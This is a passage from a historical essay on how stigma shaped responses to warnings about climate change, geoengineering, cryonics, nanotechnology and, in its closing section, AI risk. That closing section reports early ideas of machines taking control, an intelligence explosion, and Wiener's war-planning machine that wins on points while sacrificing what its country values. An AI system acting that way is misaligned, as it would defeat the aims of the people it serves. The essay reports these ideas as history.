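The same theory had more prestigious supporters, whose reception gives a rough test of how much status mattered. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius, who won a Nobel Prize in 1903, had calculated in 1896 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5–6°C. Experts rejected this because of the tube experiment and ignored his long reply. In 1931 E. O. Hulburt, a professional physicist at the US Naval Research Laboratory, calculated about 4°C, and hardly anyone noticed. Callendar,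 an amateur, received more attention than Hulburt. A leading journal published his paper with the society's discussion of it, and textbooks of the 1940s and 1950s routinely mentioned him. Simpson's remark was snobbish, but an eminent climatologist with the same data would probably have met the same objections.

Callendar thought experts found the idea of humans changing the climate "very repugnant". Most scientists believed nature kept itself in balance. According to AIP's *The Public and Climate Change* (2026), geologists held this view more firmly because their opponents had explained the landscape by Noah's Flood and other supernatural catastrophes. That association was a weak form of contamination, since it made sudden change sound unscientific whoever proposed it. Its effect on Callendar's critics is impossible to measure.

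The mistaken refutation slowed the early study of climate change more than any stigma did, because scientists had no reason to study an effect they thought impossible. Weart writes in *The Discovery of the Risk of Global Warming* (1997) that scientists learned almost nothing of value about the subject for more than half a century after 1896.

Military funding changed this in the 1950s. Weapons engineers needed to know how infrared radiation travels through air, and new measurements showed that the supposedly solid bands of absorption were clusters of narrow lines with gaps between them. In 1956 the physicist Gilbert Plass used a computer to calculate that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 3–4°C of warming. The oceanographer Roger Revelle found that the chemistry of seawater limits how much extra carbon dioxide the ocean's surface can hold. In 1960 Charles David Keeling reported that carbon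 dioxide in the air was rising, based on two years of Antarctic measurements.

### From the first report to a treaty

Official recognition began only five years after Keeling's result. In November 1965 a panel of President Johnson's science advisers warned that by 2000 the increase in carbon dioxide might cause "measurable and perhaps marked changes in climate". There is little sign that anyone found the subject embarrassing. But this was a very modest step, since the advisers did not propose burning less fuel.

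Many experts were still unconvinced. In 1970 the climatologist Helmut Landsberg thought warming might reach 2°C in 400 years at worst, and Lamb pointed out that the northern hemisphere had been cooling since the 1940s. The scientific case became much stronger in 1979, when the meteorologist Jule Charney led a National Academy of Sciences study at the White House's request. Charney's group estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by 1.5–4.5°C and found no reason to believe that the resulting changes would be negligible.

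In 1983 the Environmental Protection Agency said that future warming could be catastrophic. Days later another National Academy of Sciences report was much calmer, and Reagan administration officials used it to call the agency "alarmist". The label doesn't by itself show reputational contamination, because officials who preferred to wait could cite the country's most respected scientific body.

The event that focused attention on climate change came in the hot, dry summer of 1988. James Hansen, who ran a NASA climate institute in New York, had testified the previous November to little notice. He suggested to Senator Timothy Wirth's staff that a hearing would work better in warm weather. On 23 June, with Washington at a record temperature for the date, Hansen told senators he was 99% confident that a long-term warming trend was under way. He strongly suspected that the greenhouse effect was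 the cause. Afterwards he told reporters that it was time to "stop waffling so much".

Several respected scientists publicly rebuked Hansen. AIP's *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2026) attributes their discomfort less to what he said than to his combative tone and the press coverage. Some journalists reported that he was virtually certain the greenhouse effect had caused that summer's drought, when his claim was about the odds of hot summers. Hansen (2021) explains in a draft memoir that he defined a "hot" summer as one that would have ranked among the ten hottest of the thirty between 1951 and 1980, which made the normal chance about 33%. He argued that warming was already large enough to change such chances.

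Hansen's colleagues reasonably questioned how strongly the evidence tied the warming to greenhouse gases, a link that became much clearer in the 1990s. Some were also protecting their reputations. Syukuro Manabe, a pioneer of climate modelling, told Weart in 1989 that he preferred to stay anonymous and publish papers, because once you enter the political arena "you lose credibility". Hansen said he had weighed the consequences of being wrong against those of not talking. His forecast that the world would be markedly warmer by the early 2000s was correct.

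Later in 1988 the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which scientists assess the research and governments approve the summaries line by line. Its first report came out in 1990. In 1992 governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which committed them to avoid dangerous interference with the climate but set no binding limits on emissions. If the evidence became adequate with the Charney report, it took nine years to create a standing body and thirteen to agree on a treaty, which is not slow for a problem whose worst effects were decades away.

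### Green politics and the fuel industry

The long delay was in adopting binding rules after 1992, and by then climate change did have a reputation problem. Environmental groups had given it little attention before 1988 because it was hard to campaign on. After the summer of 1988, they made it a main cause, alongside saving forests and opposing pollution. American conservatives already tended to regard predictions of ecological doom as left-wing propaganda, and many came to see climate warnings the same way.

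But the timing suggests that this association did not start the delay. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, signed the 1992 convention, and the Senate approved it that October. In July 1997, the Senate voted 95–0 against joining any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy or exempt developing countries. Democrats who admired environmentalists voted for the resolution too, so cost and competition explain the vote better than contempt for environmentalists. In the late 1990s, Gallup still found that just under half of both Republicans and Democrats thought the effects of global warming had begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats and two-fifths of Republicans thought so.

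Companies that sold coal and oil had the most to lose. AIP reports that Exxon's scientists had studied greenhouse warming since the 1960s and that, by 1982 at the latest, its top executives were well informed that burning fossil fuels would probably cause catastrophic warming. The company later funded groups that cast doubt on that conclusion. Distrust of environmentalists cannot explain its conduct, because the warning had come from its own staff.

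The White House also had reasons to resist. In 1989 its budget office changed testimony that Hansen was about to give to the Senate. Hansen (2024) reproduces a passage the office replaced, about measures that would slow the growth of carbon dioxide and make economic sense anyway.

Opponents of regulation even revived the idea that the sun was causing global warming. In 1992 a conservative institute publicised a new finding that northern hemisphere temperatures had followed the length of the sunspot cycle, and suggested that the sun might explain all of the century's warming. One of the institute's founders was Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences. A reanalysis in 2004 found that errors in the data had produced the match. The claim had gained a hearing despite its poor track record because its supporter had high standing and its conclusion was convenient.

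Experiments suggest that both the proposed remedy and the messenger affect what people believe about the climate. In *Solution Aversion* (2014), the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay gave Americans the same scientific statement about rising temperatures, from the same source, but with different policies attached. When the policy was government regulation, 22% of Republicans accepted the forecast, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market. In *Shifting Republican views on climate change through targeted advertising* (2021), Matthew Goldberg and colleagues changed the messenger instead, showing Republicans in two congressional districts videos of conservatives and evangelical Christians. Belief that climate change is real, human-made and harmful rose by several percentage points. So some contamination is real, but the policy made a much bigger difference than the messenger,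 as far as two such different experiments can be compared.

### Did climate scientists understate the danger?

*Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), by Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues, argued that climate scientists tend to understate their findings, although critics often call them alarmist. The researchers' explanation was that scientists value restraint and dispassion, and so hold a dramatic result to a higher standard than a dull one before they will put their names to it. They also gave an example from research on the ozone layer. Their explanation resembles the models in which honest advisers avoid sounding like zealots, but a scientist can follow these norms without fearing that label.

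Their evidence came largely from comparing earlier projections with what happened. In 2007, Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues had found that the sea was rising faster than the IPCC's 2001 report projected, and Julienne Stroeve and colleagues had found that Arctic ice was shrinking about three times as fast as in climate models. The table adds two comparisons that don't fit this pattern, one of which is a 2025 study of sea level by Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues.

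| Projection | Projected | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sea-level rise, 1993–2006 (2001 report) | Under 2 mm a year | 3.3 mm a year |
| Loss of September Arctic sea ice, 1953–2006 (models for the 2007 report) | 2.5% a decade | 7.8% a decade |
| Sea-level rise over 30 years (second report, mid-1990s) | About 8 cm | About 9 cm |
| Warming after 1990 (1990 report, high emissions) | About 0.3°C a decade | About 0.2°C a decade |

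The 1990 report overestimated warming partly because emissions of some gases grew more slowly than assumed. In the broadest test of temperature forecasts, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) compared 17 model projections published between 1970 and 2007 with later observations. Ten were consistent with the observations, and the number rose to 14 after the researchers corrected for the actual amounts of greenhouse gases and other influences. The researchers found no general tendency to underestimate warming.

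Sea level and ice fit the "least drama" idea better. The IPCC's 2007 report projected a rise of 18–59 cm by the end of the century, but left out any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow because scientists had no agreed way to calculate it. Even the successful forecast from the 1990s underestimated the ice sheets' contribution by about 2 cm, and was nearly right overall because other errors offset this. Andra Garner and colleagues (2018) compiled more than 70 studies of future sea level and found that the studies' upper estimates were generally higher than the IPCC's. They suggested that committees that need consensus may favour cautious numbers, but also that the studies may have defined "upper" differently. None of this shows that fear for their reputations made scientists cautious. Leaving out a process that nobody can model is defensible, but a planner who reads only the headline range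 will underestimate the risk.

### Chemtrails and research on reflecting sunlight

In 1965, the only remedy President Johnson's advisers discussed was making the Earth reflect more sunlight, perhaps by scattering bright particles over the oceans. Researchers now mostly consider spraying particles into the stratosphere from aircraft, which would imitate the cooling after a large volcanic eruption. Nobody has done this on a scale that could affect the climate.

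Aircraft leave white trails because water vapour from their engines freezes in cold air. According to the chemtrails conspiracy theory, the trails are chemicals that governments spray in secret. In a 2016 survey, Dustin Tingley and Gernot Wagner found that about 10% of Americans thought this completely true and a further 20–30% somewhat true, with no clear difference between political parties. Another team asked 77 experts on atmospheric chemistry and pollution that year whether they had seen evidence of a secret programme, and 76 said no.

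*Conspiracy spillovers and geoengineering* (Ramit Debnath and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 815,000 English-language tweets with the hashtag #geoengineering from 2009 to 2021. The chemtrails conspiracy theory shaped much of the conversation and spread from there into political debates in the United States, Britain, India and Sweden. Negative emotions increased after researchers announced projects or experiments, while positive ones increased after news about rules for the technology. People who use that hashtag are not typical of the public, so the study is better evidence of how the conspiracy theory spreads online than of what most people think.

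The belief has also affected the law. In 2024 Tennessee banned releasing substances to alter the weather or the intensity of sunlight, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Florida made a violation a felony punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $100,000, and told its environment department to set up an online form for residents to report suspicious activity. Since no such programme exists, most reports will presumably be about ordinary aircraft trails. In July 2025 the federal Environmental Protection Agency published web pages explaining what the trails are and stating that the government was not spraying anything to reflect sunlight.

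Belief in chemtrails helps to explain these state bans, which would also stop a small outdoor experiment by a university and so hurt researchers unconnected to the imaginary programme. There are also serious arguments against the research that have nothing to do with chemtrails. Cooling the planet this way could shift rainfall, governments might use it as an excuse to keep burning fuel, and stopping suddenly would cause very rapid warming. Hundreds of academics have called for an international agreement not to use it. In 2021, for reasons unrelated to chemtrails, a Harvard team cancelled a balloon test in Sweden after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region. The project ended in 2024 without a flight.

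## What did the association with cryonics cost cryobiology and nanotechnology?

Cryobiologists study living things at low temperatures, and some of them supported cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them. In 1982 their professional body, the Society for Cryobiology, gave its governors the power to expel such members. Researchers who study reflecting sunlight cannot do the same to believers in chemtrails, who were never their colleagues.

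The fullest history of the quarrel is by Mike Darwin, who in the 1980s was president of Alcor, now the largest cryonics organisation. In *Cold War*, Darwin (1991) calls the conflict a war and himself one of its generals. Some of his claims rest on anonymous informants, so the Society's own documents are more reliable where they exist.

### From cautious contact to a by-law

Cryonics grew out of the biologist Christopher Polge's discovery in 1949 that sperm could survive freezing. In 1964 Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher in Michigan, argued that people might too, and in 1967 cryonicists froze their first person, a psychology professor named James Bedford. But organs are much harder to freeze than cells. *Brain Freeze*, by Song and Dever, explains that most of the cells in a frozen kidney survive thawing, but the organ fails because ice crushes the connections between them. Aurelia Song is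 a preservation researcher who once signed up with the cryonics organization Alcor.

Some cryobiologists were willing to work with cryonicists at first. In 1968, according to a New York cryonicist, Arthur Rowe gave the local cryonics group friendly advice over the telephone on how to freeze its first patient, though he later liked to compare reviving a frozen person to turning hamburger back into a cow. Five cryobiologists sat on a cryonics advisory council in March 1969. Darwin writes that colleagues had pressed all of them to resign by early 1970. One of the five, Armand Karow, had accepted cryonicists' money for research on freezing rat hearts, and told Darwin that he lost a place on the editorial board of the Society's journal as a result.

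Cryonicists also did a lot to earn their bad reputation. The California group that froze Bedford relied on relatives to keep paying for refrigeration. When the payments stopped, the group collapsed and every body except Bedford's thawed. In 1981 a California jury awarded damages to some of the families.

That June, Darwin attended the Society's annual meeting, where a session chairman invited him to show slides of a cryonics procedure to about 15 people. An informant later told him that rumours had spread about pictures of severed heads, which Darwin says he never showed. The informant also said that officers of the Society had asked what would have happened if a reporter had been in the room.

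By September the Society's president, Harold Meryman, had drafted a policy on "cadaver freezing". A blog post, *Society for Cryobiology statements on cryonics*, collects the drafts from Alcor's website. One said that encouraging people to pay for the procedure "borders more on fraud than either faith or science". Another put the chance of revival at zero. Meryman then worried that this language would cause controversy, and suggested that the governors "draw a clear line between what is science" and what is merely a mortuary practice. Sociologists call drawing such a line boundary-work. The cryonicists' newsletter, Cryonics (1982), printed his suggestion from a leaked agenda. After Darwin threatened to sue, the Society dropped the word "fraud" and called freezing the dead "an act of faith, not science".

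A by-law that took effect in September 1982 allowed the Society for Cryobiology's governors, by a two-thirds vote, to refuse or expel anyone whose conduct they thought harmful to the Society, including anyone who practised or promoted "freezing deceased persons in the anticipation of their reanimation". It was still in the Society's *Bylaws* (1995). The governors could choose whether to act, though people often describe the by-law as a ban. A member facing expulsion had 14 days' notice and could petition them. Turnout for the vote on the new by-laws was 46%, and 92% of those who voted supported them. Darwin names nobody whom the governors expelled under the clause.

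In December 2017 the Society removed the reference to freezing the dead but kept its general power to exclude people who misrepresent cryobiology (Cryonics, 2018). In a new position statement in 2018, it called storing a body in the hope of revival "an act of speculation or hope, not science" and said the practice was outside its purview. The Society's scientific judgement had hardly changed in 36 years, but it no longer singled out the people who disagreed.

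Cryonics had become more respectable in the meantime. CASTAC's *Cryonics in the Cradle of Technocivilization*, an essay on an anthropology blog, attributes this mainly to cryonics' links with other projects, such as research on ageing, and to wealthy supporters in Silicon Valley, rather than to any breakthrough in freezing people. If so, cryonics gained credibility from its associations, which had earlier damaged its reputation.

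### The cryobiologists' reasons

In a 1986 letter to the Society's lawyer, which Darwin quotes at length, Society director Peter Mazur gave the reasons for keeping cryonicists away. He wrote that their approach had no scientific validity, that they attracted bad publicity, and that they charged their clients money. He also feared that their presence would have a "highly detrimental effect on a legitimate field of science", harm the careers of people working in it, and drive away members.

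The first of these reasons was sound. No one has ever revived a mammal from the temperatures at which cryonicists store bodies. Darwin's own experiments with his colleague Jerry Leaf at Alcor in the 1980s gave further grounds for doubt. They varied the delay between a cat's heart stopping and the start of the procedure. According to Song and Dever, even 30 minutes caused extensive damage to the connections between brain cells, and many cryonics patients wait far longer. The concern about fees was also fair, because a company selling an unproven service can use membership of a scientific society to advertise it.

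Mazur feared that association with cryonics would harm cryobiology and the careers of people in it, and the letter shows how much this fear mattered. He sorted "body-freezers" into three categories. People who kept their support for cryonics private and otherwise worked as ordinary cryobiologists did not worry him much. Publicly known cryonicists whose work was scientifically adequate caused "the most problem", though they should have caused the least if the only purpose had been to keep out bad science.

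The Society had faced such a case in June 1985, when cryonicists presented research on replacing dogs' blood and cooling the animals to just above freezing. Darwin reports that the Society's president and treasurer both defended the work, and that the researchers had agreed to leave out their affiliation and source of funds. The board voted ten to none, with one abstention, not to publish the two abstracts. Its stated reason, in minutes quoted by Darwin, was that publication "would be detrimental to the Society for Cryobiology". The minutes do not mention any scientific fault. In 1989 the Society's vice-president, appearing on television with Darwin, denied that the Society excluded anyone doing genuine science.

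Stigma also seems to have made some critics careless. On Australian television in 1990, Alan Trounson, an expert on freezing embryos, said that ice would form inside a cryonics patient's cells even at slow cooling rates and destroy them. Darwin replied by citing a review by Mazur, who was himself unsympathetic to cryonics. Mazur had found that slowly cooled cells lose their water before it can freeze inside them. For human embryos, the risk of ice inside the cells begins at about 3°C a minute, and cryonicists cooled their patients at about 0.06°C a minute. Trounson's conclusion may still have been right, because ice between the cells and the loss of water also do serious damage.

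### What organ preservation lost

Phelan (2026) notes in *Scientists Just Revived Pig Kidneys Frozen for a Year* that doctors have to transplant a heart or lung within about six hours and a kidney within about 36. If hospitals could store organs for months, they would save many lives. Darwin argues that the quarrel over cryonics held back research on organ storage, because cryobiology drove away money and highly motivated young scientists.

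The main alternative to freezing is vitrification. Researchers fill an organ's blood vessels with enough antifreeze that the water in it hardens into a glass as it cools, instead of forming ice crystals. Greg Fahy, who developed the method for organs in the 1980s, had close ties to cryonics. He was the Society's treasurer in 1985, so the by-law did not force everyone with such ties out of the field. He later worked at 21st Century Medicine, which Song and Dever call "the de facto research arm of Alcor".

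Fahy's group vitrified a rabbit's kidney, warmed it and transplanted it as the animal's only kidney. *Scientific Justification of Cryonics Practice* reports that it kept the rabbit alive "indefinitely", and adds that Alcor uses the same antifreeze mixture on its patients. The review *Winter is coming* gives a figure of 48 days. The kidney had stayed vitrified for only eight minutes and worked poorly, and the group never repeated the success.

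The obstacle was warming, because ice can form then as well as during cooling, and preventing it requires a much faster change in temperature. With the mixture used on rats in *Vitrification and nanowarming enable long-term organ cryopreservation and life-sustaining kidney transplantation* (Han, Rao and colleagues, 2023), a kidney has to cool by at least 2°C a minute but warm by about 50°C a minute. Heat applied to the surface takes roughly four times as long to reach the middle of an organ twice as thick. Uneven warming can also crack the vitrified organ.

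Han and colleagues, at the University of Minnesota, solved this by heating the kidney from inside. They added tiny particles of iron oxide to the antifreeze. After storing the kidney, they put it in a coil that produced a rapidly alternating magnetic field. The field made the particles give off heat throughout the organ, which warmed by 72°C a minute. The researchers then washed out the particles. Five rats whose own kidneys had been removed received these kidneys, and all five survived the 30 days of the study. The transplanted kidneys worked badly for two to three weeks and then recovered.

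| Vitrified kidney | Time in storage | Result after transplant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rabbit (Fahy's group) | 8 minutes | One animal lived 48 days with poor kidney function |
| Rat (2023) | Up to 100 days | All five animals lived to the end of the 30-day study, with normal function by then |
| Pig (2026) | Months, and in one case over a year | Kidneys made urine, but have not yet sustained life over the long term |

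Pig kidneys are about the size of human ones, so the Minnesota group's latest result is an important step. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says that Erik Finger, who co-led the work, did not have high hopes for the approach ten years earlier. Engineers first had to show that the method worked on larger volumes. *Physical vitrification and nanowarming at liter-scale CPA volumes* notes that earlier attempts to vitrify up to 1.5 litres had failed because of ice and cracks.

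This history gives Darwin some support. The Minnesota group's antifreeze for rats included two chemicals from 21st Century Medicine that block ice growth, so work by people with cryonics ties contributed directly to the first repeatable success. More researchers and money might have produced it sooner. But the field lacked a way to warm organs quickly and evenly. Developing one took magnetic particles and mechanical engineers, and nothing suggests that quarrels over cryonics delayed either. Cryonicists also had little money to offer in the early years. Darwin mentions that they turned down a sympathetic cryobiologist's research proposal in 1974 because they could not pay for it.

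Refusing the 1985 abstracts probably also did little harm. Other laboratories went on to study the cooling of dogs after severe blood loss, and surgeons later began testing the idea on patients dying of gunshot and stab wounds. Individuals suffered the clearest losses. Darwin describes a leading organ researcher whose supervisor threatened to fire him in 1981 over his link with cryonicists, and who hid his cryonics bracelet by wearing it on his ankle. The researcher is anonymous, so nobody can check the story.

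### Drexler and grey goo

At the Society's meeting in 1985, Darwin said that cryonicists were counting on future doctors to repair frozen bodies molecule by molecule. A cryobiologist shouted back that this was "pure science fiction". The next year Eric Drexler, an MIT-trained engineer, published *Engines of Creation*, which described machines that might make such repairs.

The machines, which Drexler called assemblers, would be about the size of large molecules and would build things by placing reactive molecules exactly where they were needed. He thought they could make almost any product cheaply, and he named the field nanotechnology, after the nanometre, a billionth of a metre. The book included a chapter on cryonics. According to CASTAC's essay, Drexler had met cryonicists through a society that promoted space colonies, and they were among the first to welcome his ideas. Several people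 in these circles were also among the first to warn about advanced AI.

One assembler would take millions of years to make an ounce of anything, so Drexler proposed that assemblers should first build copies of themselves, but he also saw a danger in this. If each machine takes 1,000 seconds to make a copy, the number of machines doubles in that time, and one machine becomes about 69 billion (2³⁶) after ten hours. Within two days they would outweigh the Earth if they had enough raw material. Drexler warned that tough machines able to feed on living things might spread like pollen and destroy all life, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". He concluded that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers".

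Officials still listened to Drexler despite his chapter on cryonics. In 1992 Senator Al Gore invited him to testify before a Senate subcommittee about the promise of nanotechnology. By then Drexler had earned a doctorate in the subject from MIT and written *Nanosystems*, a technical book that dealt with physics and chemistry and left out cryonics.

Grey goo became a problem for other scientists only when the government began to spend heavily on nanotechnology. In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative and asked Congress for about half a billion dollars for its first year. Most of the money was for new materials, electronics and medicine, which researchers by then also called nanotechnology. That spring Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in *Wired*. Joy cited Drexler's warning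 and argued that scientists should give up research on self-replicating machines. He was an insider with no stake in cryonics, and newspapers around the world took up the essay. In 2002 Michael Crichton's bestselling novel *Prey* described a swarm of microscopic machines that hunts people.

### The argument with Richard Smalley

The best-known scientist to reply was Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that assemblers were impossible for two reasons. He called the first the "fat fingers" problem. To control a chemical reaction, a machine would have to hold both the atom it was placing and the atoms nearby, and there would be no room for that many fingers because they are made of atoms too. He called the second the "sticky fingers" problem. Atoms would bond to the machine's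 fingers, which then could not let go of them.

Drexler answered in open letters, and *Chemical & Engineering News* published an exchange between him and Smalley on 1 December 2003. Drexler said he had never proposed such fingers. Ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, have none, and they build complicated molecules by bringing reactive pieces together in the right position. Smalley replied that ribosomes and enzymes work in water and can make only the kinds of things living cells make, which rules out steel or silicon chips. Drexler answered that his machines would work without water and use rigid arms to hold the reacting molecules in place. Smalley thought pushing two molecules together without something like an enzyme would seldom produce the intended reaction.

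Smalley had shown that assemblers would be very difficult, but not that they were impossible. In 2003 physicists in Japan used the tip of a microscope to remove a single silicon atom from a surface and put one back, with mechanical force alone. But this was far from a machine that could build anything useful. The British physicist Richard Jones had a more persuasive objection. At this scale, heat constantly shakes everything and surfaces stick together, so small versions of ordinary gears and arms may work badly. Cells make use of the shaking instead of resisting it. Drexler had argued in *Nanosystems* that parts made of diamond-like material would be stiff enough, but nobody has built them to test this.

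Smalley also worried about public fear of nanotechnology. In the exchange, he said that *Engines of Creation* had first interested him in the field, but he ended by telling Drexler, "you and people around you have scared our children". He had just read essays by schoolchildren, many of whom believed in self-replicating robots. Public fear threatened both the national initiative, which Smalley had campaigned for, and the company he had founded to sell carbon nanotubes, which are microscopic tubes made of carbon.

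Two days after the exchange appeared, President Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which authorised about $3.7 billion over four years. The House version of the bill had called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing, as Drexler called his proposal, was feasible. The final Act replaced this with a study of "molecular self-assembly", a process chemists already used. Drexler's supporters blamed lobbying by the nanotechnology industry. But the Act also required a study of responsible development that would cover self-replicating machines, so Congress had not completely dismissed the danger.

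Drexler revised his warning in 2004. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, he and Chris Phoenix argued that nobody would need free-moving machines that copy themselves. A desktop-sized factory could hold its tiny machines in fixed positions, like those on an assembly line, and would stop if its owner cut off the power or the special chemicals it used. Someone would therefore have to design runaway machines deliberately, at great effort and for little commercial gain. Phoenix and Drexler were more concerned about governments using such factories to produce new weapons quickly. Drexler told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

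Robert Freitas, one of his allies, had already found that the heat given off by machines consuming living matter would limit the danger. In 2000 he calculated that machines slow enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C would take some 20 months to consume all life, and that faster ones would be easier to detect. This would leave some time to respond, but it is not very reassuring.

### The quicker response to nanoparticles

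Officials responded faster to a less dramatic danger, the toxicity of very small particles. These can get deeper into the lungs than larger ones and have more surface area for their weight, so a material that is harmless in bulk may be toxic as a fine powder. In April 2003 Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Smalley's university, told a House committee that the government should fund more research on such effects, or nanotechnology might face a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops. By early 2004 two teams had reported that carbon nanotubes caused lumps of inflamed tissue in the lungs of rats and mice.

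Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering considered the dangers of both self-replicating machines and nanoparticles in a report of July 2004. The government had commissioned it in 2003, soon after newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo. The academies discussed self-replicating machines in an appendix and found no evidence that anyone would develop them in the foreseeable future. They recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new chemicals and that factories and laboratories handle them as hazardous until more was known. So the disreputable warning about grey goo may have helped to get officials interested in the risks of nanoparticles.

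| Official step | Self-replicating machines | Toxic nanoparticles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prominent warning | 1986 | About 2003 |
| Government-commissioned report | 2004, which found no need to act | 2004, which called for regulation |
| Dedicated research budget | None | About $35 million in the United States in 2005 |
| Binding rules | None | European cosmetics law of 2009, in force from 2013 |

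The people who warned about nanoparticles had higher standing than Drexler, but their warnings were also easier to test and act on. Toxicologists had studied fine dust for decades, and they could put nanoparticles into an animal's lungs and look at the result. Governments already had laws on chemicals, and companies were already selling sunscreens that contained nanoparticles. The machines Drexler warned about did not exist, so nobody could test them in a similar way. Even an official who had never heard of Drexler would have had good reason to deal with nanoparticles first.

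### Contamination, sound judgement or protection of funding?

In *The Visioneers* (2013), the historian Patrick McCray describes how Drexler's ideas helped excite the public and politicians about nanotechnology, and how leaders of the national initiative then distanced themselves from him. Sarah Kaplan and Joanna Radin (2011) reach a similar view in a study of Drexler's exchange with Smalley, which they treat as a contest over who belonged in the field. On these accounts, the scientists behaved much as the cryobiologists had. They shared a name with a group that frightened or embarrassed the public, and they separated themselves from that group to protect their own work.

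Critics probably attacked Drexler partly to protect funding. He had been making the same claims since 1986, but the sharpest attacks came after 2000, when there was suddenly a large budget to defend. The scientific doubts were also real, and they persisted even when money was available. In 2008 a British research council gave about £1.5 million to Philip Moriarty, a physicist who had criticised Drexler's proposals, to test whether a microscope tip could build structures on diamond atom by atom. The council was willing to pay for the work once a respected experimenter had proposed a test, but the work has not produced an assembler.

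Cryonics seems to have done nanotechnology little harm. It gave Drexler's critics a reason to mock him, but Smalley did not mention it in the exchange, and his technical objections did not depend on it. Grey goo, an idea from Drexler's own book, did more harm to his standing. The cryobiologists' refusal to publish the dog experiments is a much clearer case of reputational contamination, because the board gave the Society's reputation as its reason.

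It is also doubtful that exclusion delayed action on a real danger, because nobody knows whether the machines Drexler described are possible. But a feasibility study would have been cheap, and slight evidence would have been enough to justify one. The National Research Council, which advises the US government, examined his calculations in 2006, twenty years after his first book. Its committee concluded that the speed, error rate and efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It did not call molecular manufacturing impossible, and it recommended funding experiments that could settle the question.

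## Why did most researchers and officials dismiss AI risk before 2023?

The writer Samuel Butler warned in 1863 that machines might one day rule people, and several founders of computing gave similar warnings in the twentieth century. In a 1951 talk, Alan Turing said that thinking machines, once built, would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that we should eventually "have to expect the machines to take control". *Mocking AI Panic* (2015) adds that Turing thought such machines "remote" but "not astronomically remote". He expected them within a thousand years, if they came at all.

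Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, explained in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) how a machine could do great harm without malice. He described a machine that plans wars by the rules of a war game. If the rules for winning differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing everything the country values, even its survival.

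In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, argued that machine intelligence could grow very quickly. Because designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine that beat people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could design a machine better than itself, which could then do the same. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) describes this as a recurring idea in later work on the dangers of AI.

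No research programme followed. Turing died in 1954 and Wiener in 1964, and Good's paper was mostly about how to build the machine.

### The meeting at Villa Serbelloni

AI researchers discussed the dangers among themselves. In *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, Powell (2023) used archives to reconstruct a meeting of ten men at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como, in June 1972. Donald Michie, who ran machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, organised it with the Rockefeller Foundation's support. The participants listed dangers that are still familiar, such as losing control of systems too complex to understand, "political megalomaniacs" using AI, and cut-throat competition between countries. But they called for no action in the conclusion they signed, and wrote that the field needed more time to develop.

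Michie first planned to discuss only threats, under the title "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker". By the time of the meeting, the title referred to "social implications" instead, and the agenda included benefits. Meanwhile, the mathematician James Lighthill was finishing a report for a British research council in which he criticised AI research, and Michie's in particular. Powell thinks this threat to Michie's funding may have influenced the change. She also argues that the participants were disingenuous when they said it was too early to speculate, since they were happy to make forecasts.

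Fear for funding explains Michie's behaviour better than that of the Americans, whose money did not depend on Lighthill. That April, John McCarthy of Stanford, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", told Michie that programs more intelligent than people were probably possible. But nobody knew how long they would take, he said, because some fundamental discoveries were still missing, which was a reasonable ground for waiting. Michie later tried to arrange a two-year study and further conferences in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but could not find enough money or interest.

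None of this suggests that the worry was disreputable yet. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reported it openly in *Nature*, along with a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. Asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" by intelligent machines, about half of those who answered called it negligible, most of the others called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming". The question gave no time frame, so some respondents may have been thinking of a very distant future.

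### Failed promises

AI research itself had a shaky reputation. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote that the field had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". Much of the trouble came from failed predictions. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. I. J. Good, who wrote the best-known early warning, was also wrong, guessing in 1962 that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978.

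After Lighthill's report came out in 1973, the British government ended support for AI research at all but two universities. American military funding also fell. A second boom came in the 1980s with expert systems, which are programs that apply specialists' rules to narrow problems. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. McDermott warned colleagues at a 1984 conference that inflated expectations might end in an "AI winter", and by the end of the decade the market had collapsed.

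Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed this history for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. He had previously run the Singularity Institute, which campaigned on the danger, so he was not a neutral judge. He found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as possibly arriving within a few decades, in part because they had learned from the field's early over-optimism. A search for published forecasts found only three made by individuals between 1971 and 1992.

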